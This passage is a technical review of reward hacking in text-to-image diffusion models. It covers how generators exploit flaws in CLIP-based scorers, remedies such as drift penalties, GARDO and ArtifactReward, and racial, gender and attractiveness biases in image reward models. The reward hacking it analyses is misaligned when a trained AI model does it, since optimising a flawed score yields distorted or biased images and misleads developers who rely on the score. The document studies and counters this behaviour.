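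Training on a reward changes the generator, whereas selection only picks from the images it already makes. If the scorer rewards a flaw that first appears in one image in 1,000, training can make that flaw more common in the next batch, where it is rewarded more often. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that training methods for diffusion models use different algorithms but all rely on a reward signal. Changing the algorithm therefore does not correct the scorer's errors.

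### When gradients pass through the encoder

Methods such as DRaFT backpropagate from the score to the generator, so the gradient can move the generator directly toward flawed images that score well, even if it has not yet produced one by chance.

A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If a random pattern nudges each value up or down by the same tiny amount, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The gradient gives the direction to nudge each value so that the effects add up. If the score is equally sensitive to every value, this coordinated pattern moves it about 890 (√786,432) times as far as a typical random one. Attackers have long used this method to fool image classifiers with changes that people can't see.

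Kim and Sim (2026) argue in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* that reward hacking is the same kind of attack, carried out by the training procedure. The comparison isn't exact, because a tuned generator makes all its images with the same weights and can't add a separate invisible pattern to each one. It is more likely to learn a texture or colour scheme that works across its images. For example, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which introduced DRaFT, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) rewarded a generator when an ordinary image classifier labelled its pictures of mice as cats. The tuned generator kept the animals' shapes mostly unchanged and gave them cat-like textures.

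Using the reward's gradient also makes training much faster. Clark and colleagues maximised LAION's aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also leads to reward hacking. Hong, Kao and colleagues found plenty of it, as did He and colleagues, in experiments that all used reinforcement learning. Hacking may well take longer to appear with this method, and Hong, Kao and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that it resists hacking better because it doesn't use the reward's gradient.

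### Early cases: lost diversity and over-optimisation

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise LAION's aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but with more training the generator produced very similar high-scoring pictures. This collapse still happened when the team applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor, at a rate of 95%. Rewarding differences between images kept more variety but lowered aesthetic scores and made some pictures overly stylised.

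Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) instead offers a proof that it follows from the objective. For any reward, the average is highest when the generator always makes the top-scoring image. Dropout only replaces one reward with another that has its own top-scoring image.

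A reward that scores one image at a time can't measure diversity across a set of images, so a loss of diversity alone is weak evidence of a fault in the encoder. Ugly or distorted images that get high scores are much better evidence.

When Clark and colleagues used plain CLIP similarity as the reward for "a raccoon washing dishes", the score rose but the images degraded after many steps. A mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score worked much better on the same prompt. The generator tuned with this mix almost always drew the scene faithfully, while the original did so less than half the time. But it also added elaborate detail to some pictures whose prompts called for a simpler style.

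Kim and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately with CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore as the reward model. With all four, excessive training made the images less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. To test the reward models' accuracy, the team collected 27,500 images for 550 prompts, with three human labels each. On prompts that specified a number of objects, PickScore scored a correct image above an incorrect one 73% of the time, compared with 66% for ImageReward, 60% for CLIP and 57% for BLIP-2. Guessing would give 50%.

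### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared encoder-based rewards with other kinds. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps on each of these rewards:

- HPS, the preference model built on CLIP
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt
- a vision-language judge, fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt
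- HPS and the detector together

Training on each reward mostly improved that reward and the scores most similar to it. Training on the detector or the judge steadily raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of image quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector's and judge's scores, and the HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. No reward consistently raised PickScore or two judge-based scores. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

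The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and judge led to plain scenes with an object in the middle. Structural faults such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head appeared under all four rewards, so this kind of failure does not require an encoder.

Whether training made the images worse overall is less clear. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the models' outputs on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. These are its grades for consistency with the prompt and for realism, on a scale from 0 to 1:

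| Training reward | Consistency, small model | Realism, small model | Consistency, large model | Realism, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward raised both of the small model's grades from GPT-4o. For the large model, training on HPS lowered both grades, and training on the detector lowered the realism grade. If GPT-4o's grades are a fair measure of quality, HPS training meets the strict definition of reward hacking only in the large model. GPT-4o may overlook distorted objects, which would hide some of the damage.

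Scores from the team's own artefact detector, described below, did not meaningfully improve during training with any of the rewards. This supports the claim that the rewards fail to discourage distortions, but it is weaker evidence that the rewards cause them.

A separate test shows why the rewards would fail to discourage visible flaws. On the 202 pairs of clean and visibly flawed images mentioned earlier, HPS was 53% accurate, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of this size, while ImageReward was 68% accurate. LAION's aesthetic predictor preferred the clean image 42% of the time, so it favoured the flawed images slightly more often than chance would explain. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the judge did so in 149, because both mostly check whether the right objects are present. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean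 image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, the judge gave them 0.60 and 1.0, and the detector gave both 0.9.

He and colleagues found reward hacking with two other rewards. One came from a program that reads the text in an image without a contrastive encoder. The other was GenEval, which relies mainly on an object detector but uses CLIP to identify colours. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text reward for 600 steps raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds, and the preference score HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11.

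### Penalties for drifting from the original model

The most common remedy is the penalty described in the previous section, which discourages the generator from moving far from its original behaviour. In He et al.'s experiments, a generator trained for 2,000 steps on GenEval with a small penalty scored 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the same method without one. But its HPSv3 score was higher, at 10.17 compared with 6.91 without the penalty and 9.70 for the original model.

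The harm can be smaller when the reward is an encoder. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that training with Flow-GRPO on PickScore alone raised PickScore from 22.34 to 23.41 without a penalty and to 23.31 with one. The aesthetic score and ImageReward also rose in both runs, so these results don't establish whether the unpenalised generator was hacking the reward.

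A developer can also weaken the tuning after training. Clark and colleagues trained their generator through LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. Multiplying these extra weights by a number below 1 moves the generator part of the way back to its original behavior. When they trained on HPSv2 and tested with PickScore, this scaling worked better than either a drift penalty or stopping early. It also needs only one training run, whereas a drift penalty needs a separate run for each strength tried.

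In *PAST*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) strengthen the penalty as the noise clears from each image. They also stop denoising once the picture looks finished, which reduces computation by up to 66.7%. They expect the shorter runs to limit over-optimisation too, but their only evidence on reward hacking is sample images.

### Ensembles and contrasting prompts

Averaging several scorers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the example with 100 images, two scorers with independent errors would raise the winner's quality from 1.77 to 2.05 and cut the error in its score from 1.77 to 1.02. If half of each scorer's error variance came from a shared encoder, the winner's quality would be 1.90 and the error 1.42.

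Scorers sometimes disagree in ways that can help correct one scorer's error. Kim and colleagues show a pair of images for the prompt "an apple and a deer" where ImageReward scored the incorrect image much higher (1.45 against 0.80), while PickScore and CLIP ranked the two correctly. But for "a book and a teddy bear", all four of their scorers preferred the incorrect image, so no average of the four scores could have ranked the pair correctly.

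Their remedy, TextNorm, therefore changes the scores before combining them. A language model writes prompts that are easy to confuse with the original, such as "a photo of three dogs" for "a photo of two dogs". If *r*(*x*, *c*) is the reward for image *x* and prompt *c*, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the alternatives, the new reward is

$$r'(x,c)=\frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

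where *τ* is a temperature. The formula has the same form as the caption half of CLIP's contrastive loss. An image now earns a high reward only if it fits its prompt better than the alternatives, so a general look that raises the score for every prompt no longer helps much.

TextNorm's accuracy depends on the choice of alternatives. Averaged over the benchmark, the chance of ranking a correct image above an incorrect one rose from 76% with PickScore alone to 78% with alternatives from a language model, but fell to 64% with random ones. Using the language model's alternatives and combining PickScore with ImageReward raised it to 82%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team tuned TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark.

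Kim and colleagues then asked people to compare the tuned generators' images. With a mild form of training on selected images, people preferred TextNorm's images for faithfulness to the prompt about twice as often as they preferred the alternatives, and image quality was about the same or slightly better. With reinforcement learning, faithfulness improved even more but image quality fell. The team suspects quality fell because its human labels were mainly about faithfulness. If so, this is another case of generators being optimised for what the labels measured.

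### GARDO: penalising only suspicious images

A uniform drift penalty also holds back images that deserve their high scores. GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, tries to penalise only images with undeserved high scores. For each image in a batch, it calculates the share of other images that the image beats on the main reward, then subtracts the average share that the image beats on two auxiliary scorers, LAION's aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% and 40% on the auxiliary scorers gets a suspiciously high 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. GARDO applies the drift penalty only to about the top 10% of images by this measure.

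GARDO also updates the reference model periodically, so the penalty doesn't permanently hold the generator near its starting point. To preserve variety, it gives more credit to above-average images that look different from the rest of their group. Finally, it doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, because doing so magnifies meaningless differences between similar scores.

These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

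| | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 15.6 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 24.95 |

With GARDO, the model learned as fast as it did without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score was still slightly below the original model's. A developer who cares more about general appeal than about GenEval might reasonably prefer the uniform penalty.

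Letting a generator move further from the original model can also help it handle prompts unlike those it was trained on. He et al. trained generators on prompts with one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model produced the right number 1% of the time, a generator trained with a moderate uniform penalty 9%, and one trained with GARDO 38%.

### Flattened rewards

Kim and Sim's remedy is aimed at gradient-based training. They suspect that false high scores tend to be fragile: the image sits on a narrow spike, and a slight change to its pixels makes the score drop. An image that people like should keep most of its score after such a change. They therefore replace the reward with the lowest value in a small neighbourhood of the image, estimated with a single step against the gradient:

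$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Here *ρ* is the size of the neighbourhood. This rule gives a narrow spike a low reward, but a broad peak keeps its high reward. The full method, RSA-FT, also applies a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights. It does not change the reward model, but each update needs extra gradient calculations.

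To test the idea, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how sharply the reward fell around the generated images. Sharper rewards went with lower PickScores (a correlation of −0.80) and lower ImageReward scores (−0.67). Sharpness and the scores could both change simply because training goes on, so the correlations alone don't show that sharpness causes hacking.

The gains varied with the training method. For AlignProp, a relative of DRaFT, flattening raised HPSv2.1 from 24.93 to 32.02 and ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53. For ReFL on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, HPSv2.1 rose only from 31.22 to 31.43 and PickScore from 22.37 to 22.41. Some of the benefit may come from generally better optimisation, since the score closest to the training reward also rose. Seventeen people compared the images and tended to prefer the flattened versions, but Kim and Sim say this comparison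 was too small to be conclusive.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, a scorer for unrealistic artefacts, which the existing rewards missed. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with a question about whether an image contains such artefacts, and the reward is the probability that the model answers "no". With about 200 labelled examples, they used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question repeatedly so that it would separate clean images from flawed ones. The final version includes instructions to look for faults such as blending errors and odd object placement, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

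ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 image pairs. This figure would overestimate its accuracy if the pairs overlap with the examples used to tune the question.

Hong and colleagues added it to the four rewards above and to T2I-R1, a published mix that includes HPS, in both sizes of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o's realism grade rose by 0.05 to 0.19 in all ten comparisons, and its consistency grade rose in nine. The large model trained on HPS gained the most realism, going from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the original model's 0.547. But the aesthetic grade fell by 0.05 to 0.09 in every run that included HPS, probably because the colours became less intense.

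ArtifactReward is also a fixed scorer, so a generator might learn to exploit it in a longer training run. Wang and colleagues describe methods that keep updating the scorer as the generator changes, but warn that the scorer and generator can develop the same blind spots unless the scorer is checked against new human judgements.

### Test scorers that share an encoder

Most of these results depend on scorers that the generator wasn't trained on. This test is weaker if the scorer and the reward model share an encoder. If an encoder gives a warped racket nearly the same embedding as a normal one, a head on that embedding can't tell them apart, and a fine-tuned version of the encoder may miss some of the same defects. Both scores can then rise while the pictures get worse.

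| Remedy | Reward in training | Main tests | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling down LoRA weights | HPSv2 | PickScore | Both are versions of CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| TextNorm | ImageReward and PickScore | People | None |
| GARDO | Text reader or GenEval | Five scorers and a diversity measure | Two of the test scorers also decide which images to penalise; GenEval uses CLIP for colours, and three of the test scorers are built on CLIP |
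| Flattened reward | HPSv2 | HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward; 17 people | HPSv2.1 and PickScore use the same type of encoder as the reward; ImageReward uses BLIP |
| ArtifactReward | HPS, detector, judge or a mix | GPT-4o and two fine-tuned judges | No obvious overlap, but all the tests are themselves models |

GARDO's diversity result has a similar weakness. Training gave extra reward for differences between images, measured with embeddings from DINOv3, an image-only encoder, and the reported diversity score appears to use the same embeddings. HPSv3 is a more independent check on GARDO because it is built on a vision-language model and was not used in training.

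Hong and colleagues' experiment suggests that a test can mislead when its scorer shares an encoder with the reward model, but doesn't always. During training on HPS, the aesthetic score, which is also built on CLIP, rose along with HPS. PickScore didn't rise consistently, even though it started from the same type of CLIP model as HPSv2, so checking it would have given the developers a useful warning.

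When a list of reward models is long, it is easy to miss that several are versions of the same encoder. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses five reward models: CLIP, HPSv2.1, PickScore, GenEval and a text reader. The first three are all versions of CLIP, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

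## Demographic, beauty and style bias in image reward models

Optimising for a reward can change a picture without making it look wrong. The person in it may become younger, prettier, lighter-skinned or less dressed, although the prompt asked for none of this. Most image reward models combine an encoder with human preference data, and either could cause these changes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested plain CLIP alongside the preference models, which helps to separate the encoder's effect from that of the preference data.

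### People who change during optimisation

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied ReNO, which optimises the starting noise, to three fast generators, using 100 steps per picture and one reward at a time.

One experiment used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", which combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday objects and settings. A classifier rated each picture's sexual content as neutral, low, medium or high before and after optimisation, and anything above neutral counted as sexualised. Optimisation with PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones.

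The classifier might flag women more readily than men, as some nudity detectors do, so the team also measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin. PickScore increased the share of bare skin 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones, so the classifier alone doesn't account for the gap. PickScore's training data could plausibly explain it, because an earlier analysis found child sexual abuse material among the images. But nobody has tested this by retraining PickScore without the sexual images.

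A further experiment tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt mentions neither. It worked like this:

1. The team chose 15 occupations and combined them with four racial groups and two genders. For each combination, a separate generator made three reference pictures, for example of a Black female doctor.
2. A search adjusted the starting noise until the generator produced a similar picture from a prompt that mentioned only the occupation and setting.
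3. ReNO optimised that noise for one reward, using the same neutral prompt.
4. A program labelled the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

HPS turned 89.2% of the non-White subjects into people the program labelled White. ImageReward did so for 76.1% and plain CLIP for 36.2%. Subjects who started out White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed the apparent gender of more than 39% of female subjects to male, and CLIP did so for more than 26%.

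### How far CLIP's labels affect the race figures

The study set out to measure the bias of CLIP-based scorers, but it labelled race with a program that was itself based on CLIP. Like the DataComp audit, the program compared faces with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, but it used the average embedding of each of eight groups and gave each generated picture the label of the group with the closest average.

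Random labelling errors are probably too rare to explain the result. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that CLIP correctly identified race for about 95% of generated faces whose intended race was known. However, that test matched faces with written labels instead of average portraits, and it excluded Latino faces because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. The DataComp audit's version of the method often got the race of Latina women wrong, so the figures for Latino subjects are the least reliable. The figures for Black subjects are probably more reliable, and HPS and ImageReward each turned more than 80% of Black subjects White.

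A systematic error is more of a concern. If optimisation brightens a picture, CLIP might place it closer to the White portraits even though the person looks much the same. The starting pictures could also be a problem, because the search in step 2 also used CLIP to decide when a picture was similar enough. The search may have found noise that is unusual for the generator, in which case almost any further change might move the picture back towards the people the generator normally draws.

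Those people are mostly light-skinned in other generators' images. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had women and non-binary social media users rate 1,200 pictures of people from two newer generators. The raters judged 86.5% of the people to have lighter skin and 74% to be in a younger age group. The study tested generators, not reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the skew predated any preference tuning.

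Abdel Magid and colleagues controlled for the generator's habits and for a general bias in the labels by reversing the reward, so that ReNO searched for low-scoring images. This also disturbed the starting noise, and the same program labelled the results. But non-White subjects kept their apparent race more often than under the normal reward, and with HPS and ImageReward some subjects of other races became Black. If the generator's habits or label bias were the whole explanation, reversing the reward should not have made so much difference.

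A classifier that doesn't use CLIP also provides some evidence. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, trained a face generator on PickScore and labelled its pictures with a model trained on FairFace. Many non-White faces became White after training. This supports the direction of the change in the ReNO experiment, though the reward and generator were different. People or an independent classifier still need to check the exact percentages from the ReNO experiment.

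### Scores for matched pictures

To find out why optimisation changes people, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing pictures without optimising anything. They used three collections of counterfactual images, sets in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. One contains plain faces, while the other two show people at work or in other settings. For each scorer and prompt, they fitted

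$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})$$

where *s* is the score, rescaled so that scorers with different ranges are comparable. If a scorer were indifferent to who is in the picture, all the coefficients except *β*₀ would be close to zero.

The largest gender gaps in scores came from prompts naming an occupation. On average, occupations made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps for each scorer. Scorers tended to favour the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. However, they favoured men in a fair number of mostly female occupations, but not the other way round. Gaps were smaller when the picture included a uniform or a workplace, probably because these are better evidence of the occupation than the person's gender.

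For race, the pattern was different. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest for "dishonest" as well as for flattering descriptions. These two scorers give pictures of White people a higher score whatever the adjective, so they don't seem to be linking White people with good qualities. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model, did link race with good qualities. It ranked White subjects highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

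Some of the matched pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and those differences could affect the scores. But the racial rankings held across all three collections, so a quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain them.

The encoder could contribute to the general preference for White subjects. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's scores for "a photo of a person" and for a caption that also named the person's race. CLIP scored the plain caption higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the White faces in three datasets, but it usually gave the higher score to the caption that named the race when the face was Black or Asian. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't name a race, so a CLIP-based reward may treat a White doctor as the closest match.

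According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Wolfe and Caliskan found much the same in 2022. They also found that a generator guided by CLIP, a reward not trained on human choices between images, could lighten the skin of a Black person in a starting picture when the prompt mentioned national identity.

### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied the people who supply the ratings, recruiting participants online and analysing data from 47 of them. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. All the faces were presented as AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

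The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set. Neither was generated, so they should not have differed in generation quality. Participants still tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, whether they were told to rank by quality (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

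Public leaderboards rank generators by similar choices. They usually convert the results into Elo ratings, in which a rating gap corresponds to an expected share of wins:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, one with real photographs of less attractive people and the other with more attractive generated faces. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only about 12 points.

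The generated faces were 33.8 points more attractive in the first match-up, while the real faces were only 9.8 points more attractive in the second. A straight line through these two results gives about 3 Elo points per point of attractiveness, and a lead of about 19 Elo points for generated faces when both sides are equally attractive. Two results are weak evidence for a linear relationship, but they suggest that most of the 124-point lead came from attractiveness. The simulation used only faces, chosen to make the effect visible. The distortion is likely to be smaller on real leaderboards, which cover many other subjects.

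The team then tested the scorers on 16,000 pictures, made by using an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 traits, one at a time, in 100 faces. The traits included "young", "chubby" and "attractive". For four preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score at least as strongly as any other trait. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another preference model built on CLIP. It was only 0.30 for ImageReward. The result didn't depend on the caption "a photo of a face", although a detailed caption weakened the correlation for most scorers and removed it for ImageReward.

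An edit that makes a face more attractive can also change its age or make-up, or make the picture cleaner. The team therefore also scored unedited photographs, using HPSv3 because its training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. That is a modest effect for a single picture, but a generator trained on the score can still raise its scores by making every face a little more attractive.

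The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward model and the face generator with PickScore, and measured attractiveness with a separate model trained on people's ratings of photographs. As training went on, both generators produced faces that were more attractive, younger and more often female.

In a smaller test, ReNO with HPSv2.1 changed 61 of 300 faces from male to female and 3 from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues had found that ImageReward and CLIP turned women into men, but their prompts named occupations. The direction of the change evidently depends on the prompt and the reward, so it would be wrong to describe all these models as biased towards men or towards women.

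### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

People sometimes want a picture that isn't beautiful, such as a blurred snapshot or one with clashing colours or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a single standard of beauty narrows what artists and other users can make. They tested this with prompts that ask for such pictures.

They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four effects that raters normally dislike, such as poor lighting or broken shapes, to each. Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and another from the altered one. A vision-language model judged which picture better matched the altered caption, and its judgments agreed well with people's. Each scorer then chose between the same two pictures, with the altered caption as its prompt.

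| Scorer | Built on | Correlation with attractiveness | Agreement with the judge on unbeautiful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | At most 0.27 | 91% |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | CLIP | At most 0.31 | – |
| PickScore | CLIP | 0.64 | 85% |
| MPS | CLIP | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 0.68 | 57% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.30 | 76% |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model | 0.52 | 38% |

(The correlations are from Mannering and colleagues. They list only the five traits most closely related to each score, and attractiveness isn't among them for CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, so the table gives the highest value it could have.)

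HPSv3 did worse than chance. Plain BLIP matched the judge 97% of the time, so a small model could handle the task even though the prompts were long and odd. CLIP's 91% may slightly overstate its ability. Judging by the published scores, the right answer was nearly always the less beautiful picture, so a scorer that gave uglier pictures higher scores would also have done well.

The same pattern appeared with emotions. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces, then edited them to look angry, afraid or sad while changing as little else as possible. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in 19% of the angry pairs, 32% of the fearful ones and 44% of the sad ones. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. Small flaws in the edited faces might lower their scores, but HPSv2 still scored the matching face higher in 70%, 64% and 88% of similar pairs.

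A test with real photographs ruled out another explanation, that generators are just bad at making deliberately ugly pictures. The test used 2,928 photographs with intentional effects, such as motion blur or film grain, from the contest dataset AVA. For each photograph, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both against a prompt that asked for the effect. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

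About 10,000 paintings scored an average of 5.86, which would have put them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

Training on such rewards made some generators follow prompts less closely. DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards, usually left out the unbeautiful part of the prompt. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the altered caption matched that caption no better than the picture it made from the original caption did. It could draw happy faces but mostly failed to draw angry, frightened or sad ones.

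Preference tuning doesn't always make a model worse at following these prompts. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore produced more conventionally attractive pictures than the original, but it wasn't significantly more likely to miss the request. Flux Krea, which was tuned to one team's taste rather than to average taste, followed the prompts better than any other version of Flux.

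### Encoder or human ratings

The evidence suggests that beauty and style biases come mainly from the human ratings used in training. CLIP shows little of either bias before it is trained on human choices. Most reward models built on CLIP favour attractive faces, and all of them are worse than CLIP at recognising when a deliberately ugly picture fits its prompt. HPSv3 shows both biases even though it replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, which is hard to explain if CLIP's embeddings are the source. This comparison is imperfect because some vision-language models contain a CLIP encoder.

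Mannering and colleagues use LAION's aesthetic predictor as a second control. Its head was trained on people's ratings of images, so their reason for using it, that it wasn't trained on human preference data, isn't quite right. The predictor still lacks the attractiveness pattern, so human ratings don't always produce this bias. The choice of images and the question raters were asked probably matter too.

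ImageReward supports the idea that the question put to raters matters. Of the five preference models, it has the rater instructions that least emphasize personal taste and the scores least tied to attractiveness. But it also uses a different backbone, BLIP, so the instructions may not be the reason. The user study is better evidence because only the instructions differed.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender bias in video generation from human preferences to reward models to finished videos. It began with pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same activity, such as cooking or reading. Raters preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPSv2's dataset and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Both trends are weak. If raters had no preference, a split at least as uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPSv2's dataset and almost half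 the time for Pick-a-Pic.

The scorers differed much more clearly. Cai and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnic group and gender, then scored them with prompts that didn't mention gender. They also trained a video generator on three of the scorers and counted how often prompts with the word "person" produced a man. In the table, lean is measured in standard deviations, and a positive value means higher scores for men. The shares of men are calculated from the published averages.

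| Scorer | Lean in scores | Men in videos after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original video model) | – | 90% |
| CLIP | −0.07 | – |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| CLIP trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| CLIP trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in any of these studies that labels can determine the direction of a bias. The team built 2.94 million pairs of pictures that differed in gender but not in activity or ethnic group. They trained one scorer with labels that always favored the man and another with labels that always favored the woman. The two scorers started from the same CLIP encoder and trained on the same pictures, but ended up with opposite gender biases.

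However, the size of a scorer's bias poorly predicts its effect. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the scorer that Cai and colleagues had trained to prefer women. They chose not to train a neutral scorer because they expected it to reinforce the video model's existing bias towards men. The results for HPSv2.1 and PickScore, both close to neutral, make that doubtful. Training the video model with plain CLIP as the scorer would have been a fairer test.

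The study's results on ethnicity are harder to use because several scores for video models are below −0.143, the lowest value the study's formula allows.

The encoder looks most responsible for the biases in race and occupation. Optimizing for plain CLIP's score turned more than a third of non-White subjects White, and how CLIP represents "person" by default is a plausible cause. Optimizing for HPS, which starts from CLIP, did this much more often, so training on human choices seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. Some of the difference may come from ReNO's default settings, which weight each reward differently and so may change some images more than others. Occupational stereotypes appeared across scorers, including CLIP, and could come from web captions as easily as from raters.

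### Should a preference model just reflect preferences?

These findings arguably show that the models work as intended. People prefer attractive faces and sharp, cheerful pictures, so a model that predicts preferences should score them higher. Guo and colleagues accept that the behaviour isn't a technical failure, and it seems reasonable for a product to give most people what they like by default.

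Favouring attractive faces makes most sense when the prompt doesn't specify attractiveness. Someone who types "a photo of a face" may well prefer an attractive one. It makes less sense when the prompt asks for something else. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The images had matched the prompt before optimisation, and the reward model scored them higher once they no longer did. HPSv2's raters were told to consider how well a picture matched its prompt, so the model fails here by the standard of its own training task.

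A defender of HPSv3 could answer that someone might agree the blurred photograph fits the prompt and still prefer the sharp one, and that Guo and colleagues' judge was asked only about the fit. In that case, HPSv3 would be a fair model of taste but a poor reward for a tool that is supposed to follow instructions.

It would also help to know whose taste a reward model reflects. Guo and colleagues note that HPSv3's raters had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time to qualify, and that training used only pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This mostly excluded pictures that divide people, as unconventional art often does.

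The reply is weakest for race and sexualisation. A user who prompts for a doctor hasn't asked for a White one, and a user who prompts for a woman holding a book hasn't asked for less clothing. Even if the average rater did choose those pictures more often, a user who wants a sharper version of a picture of a Black doctor has no reason to want a different person.

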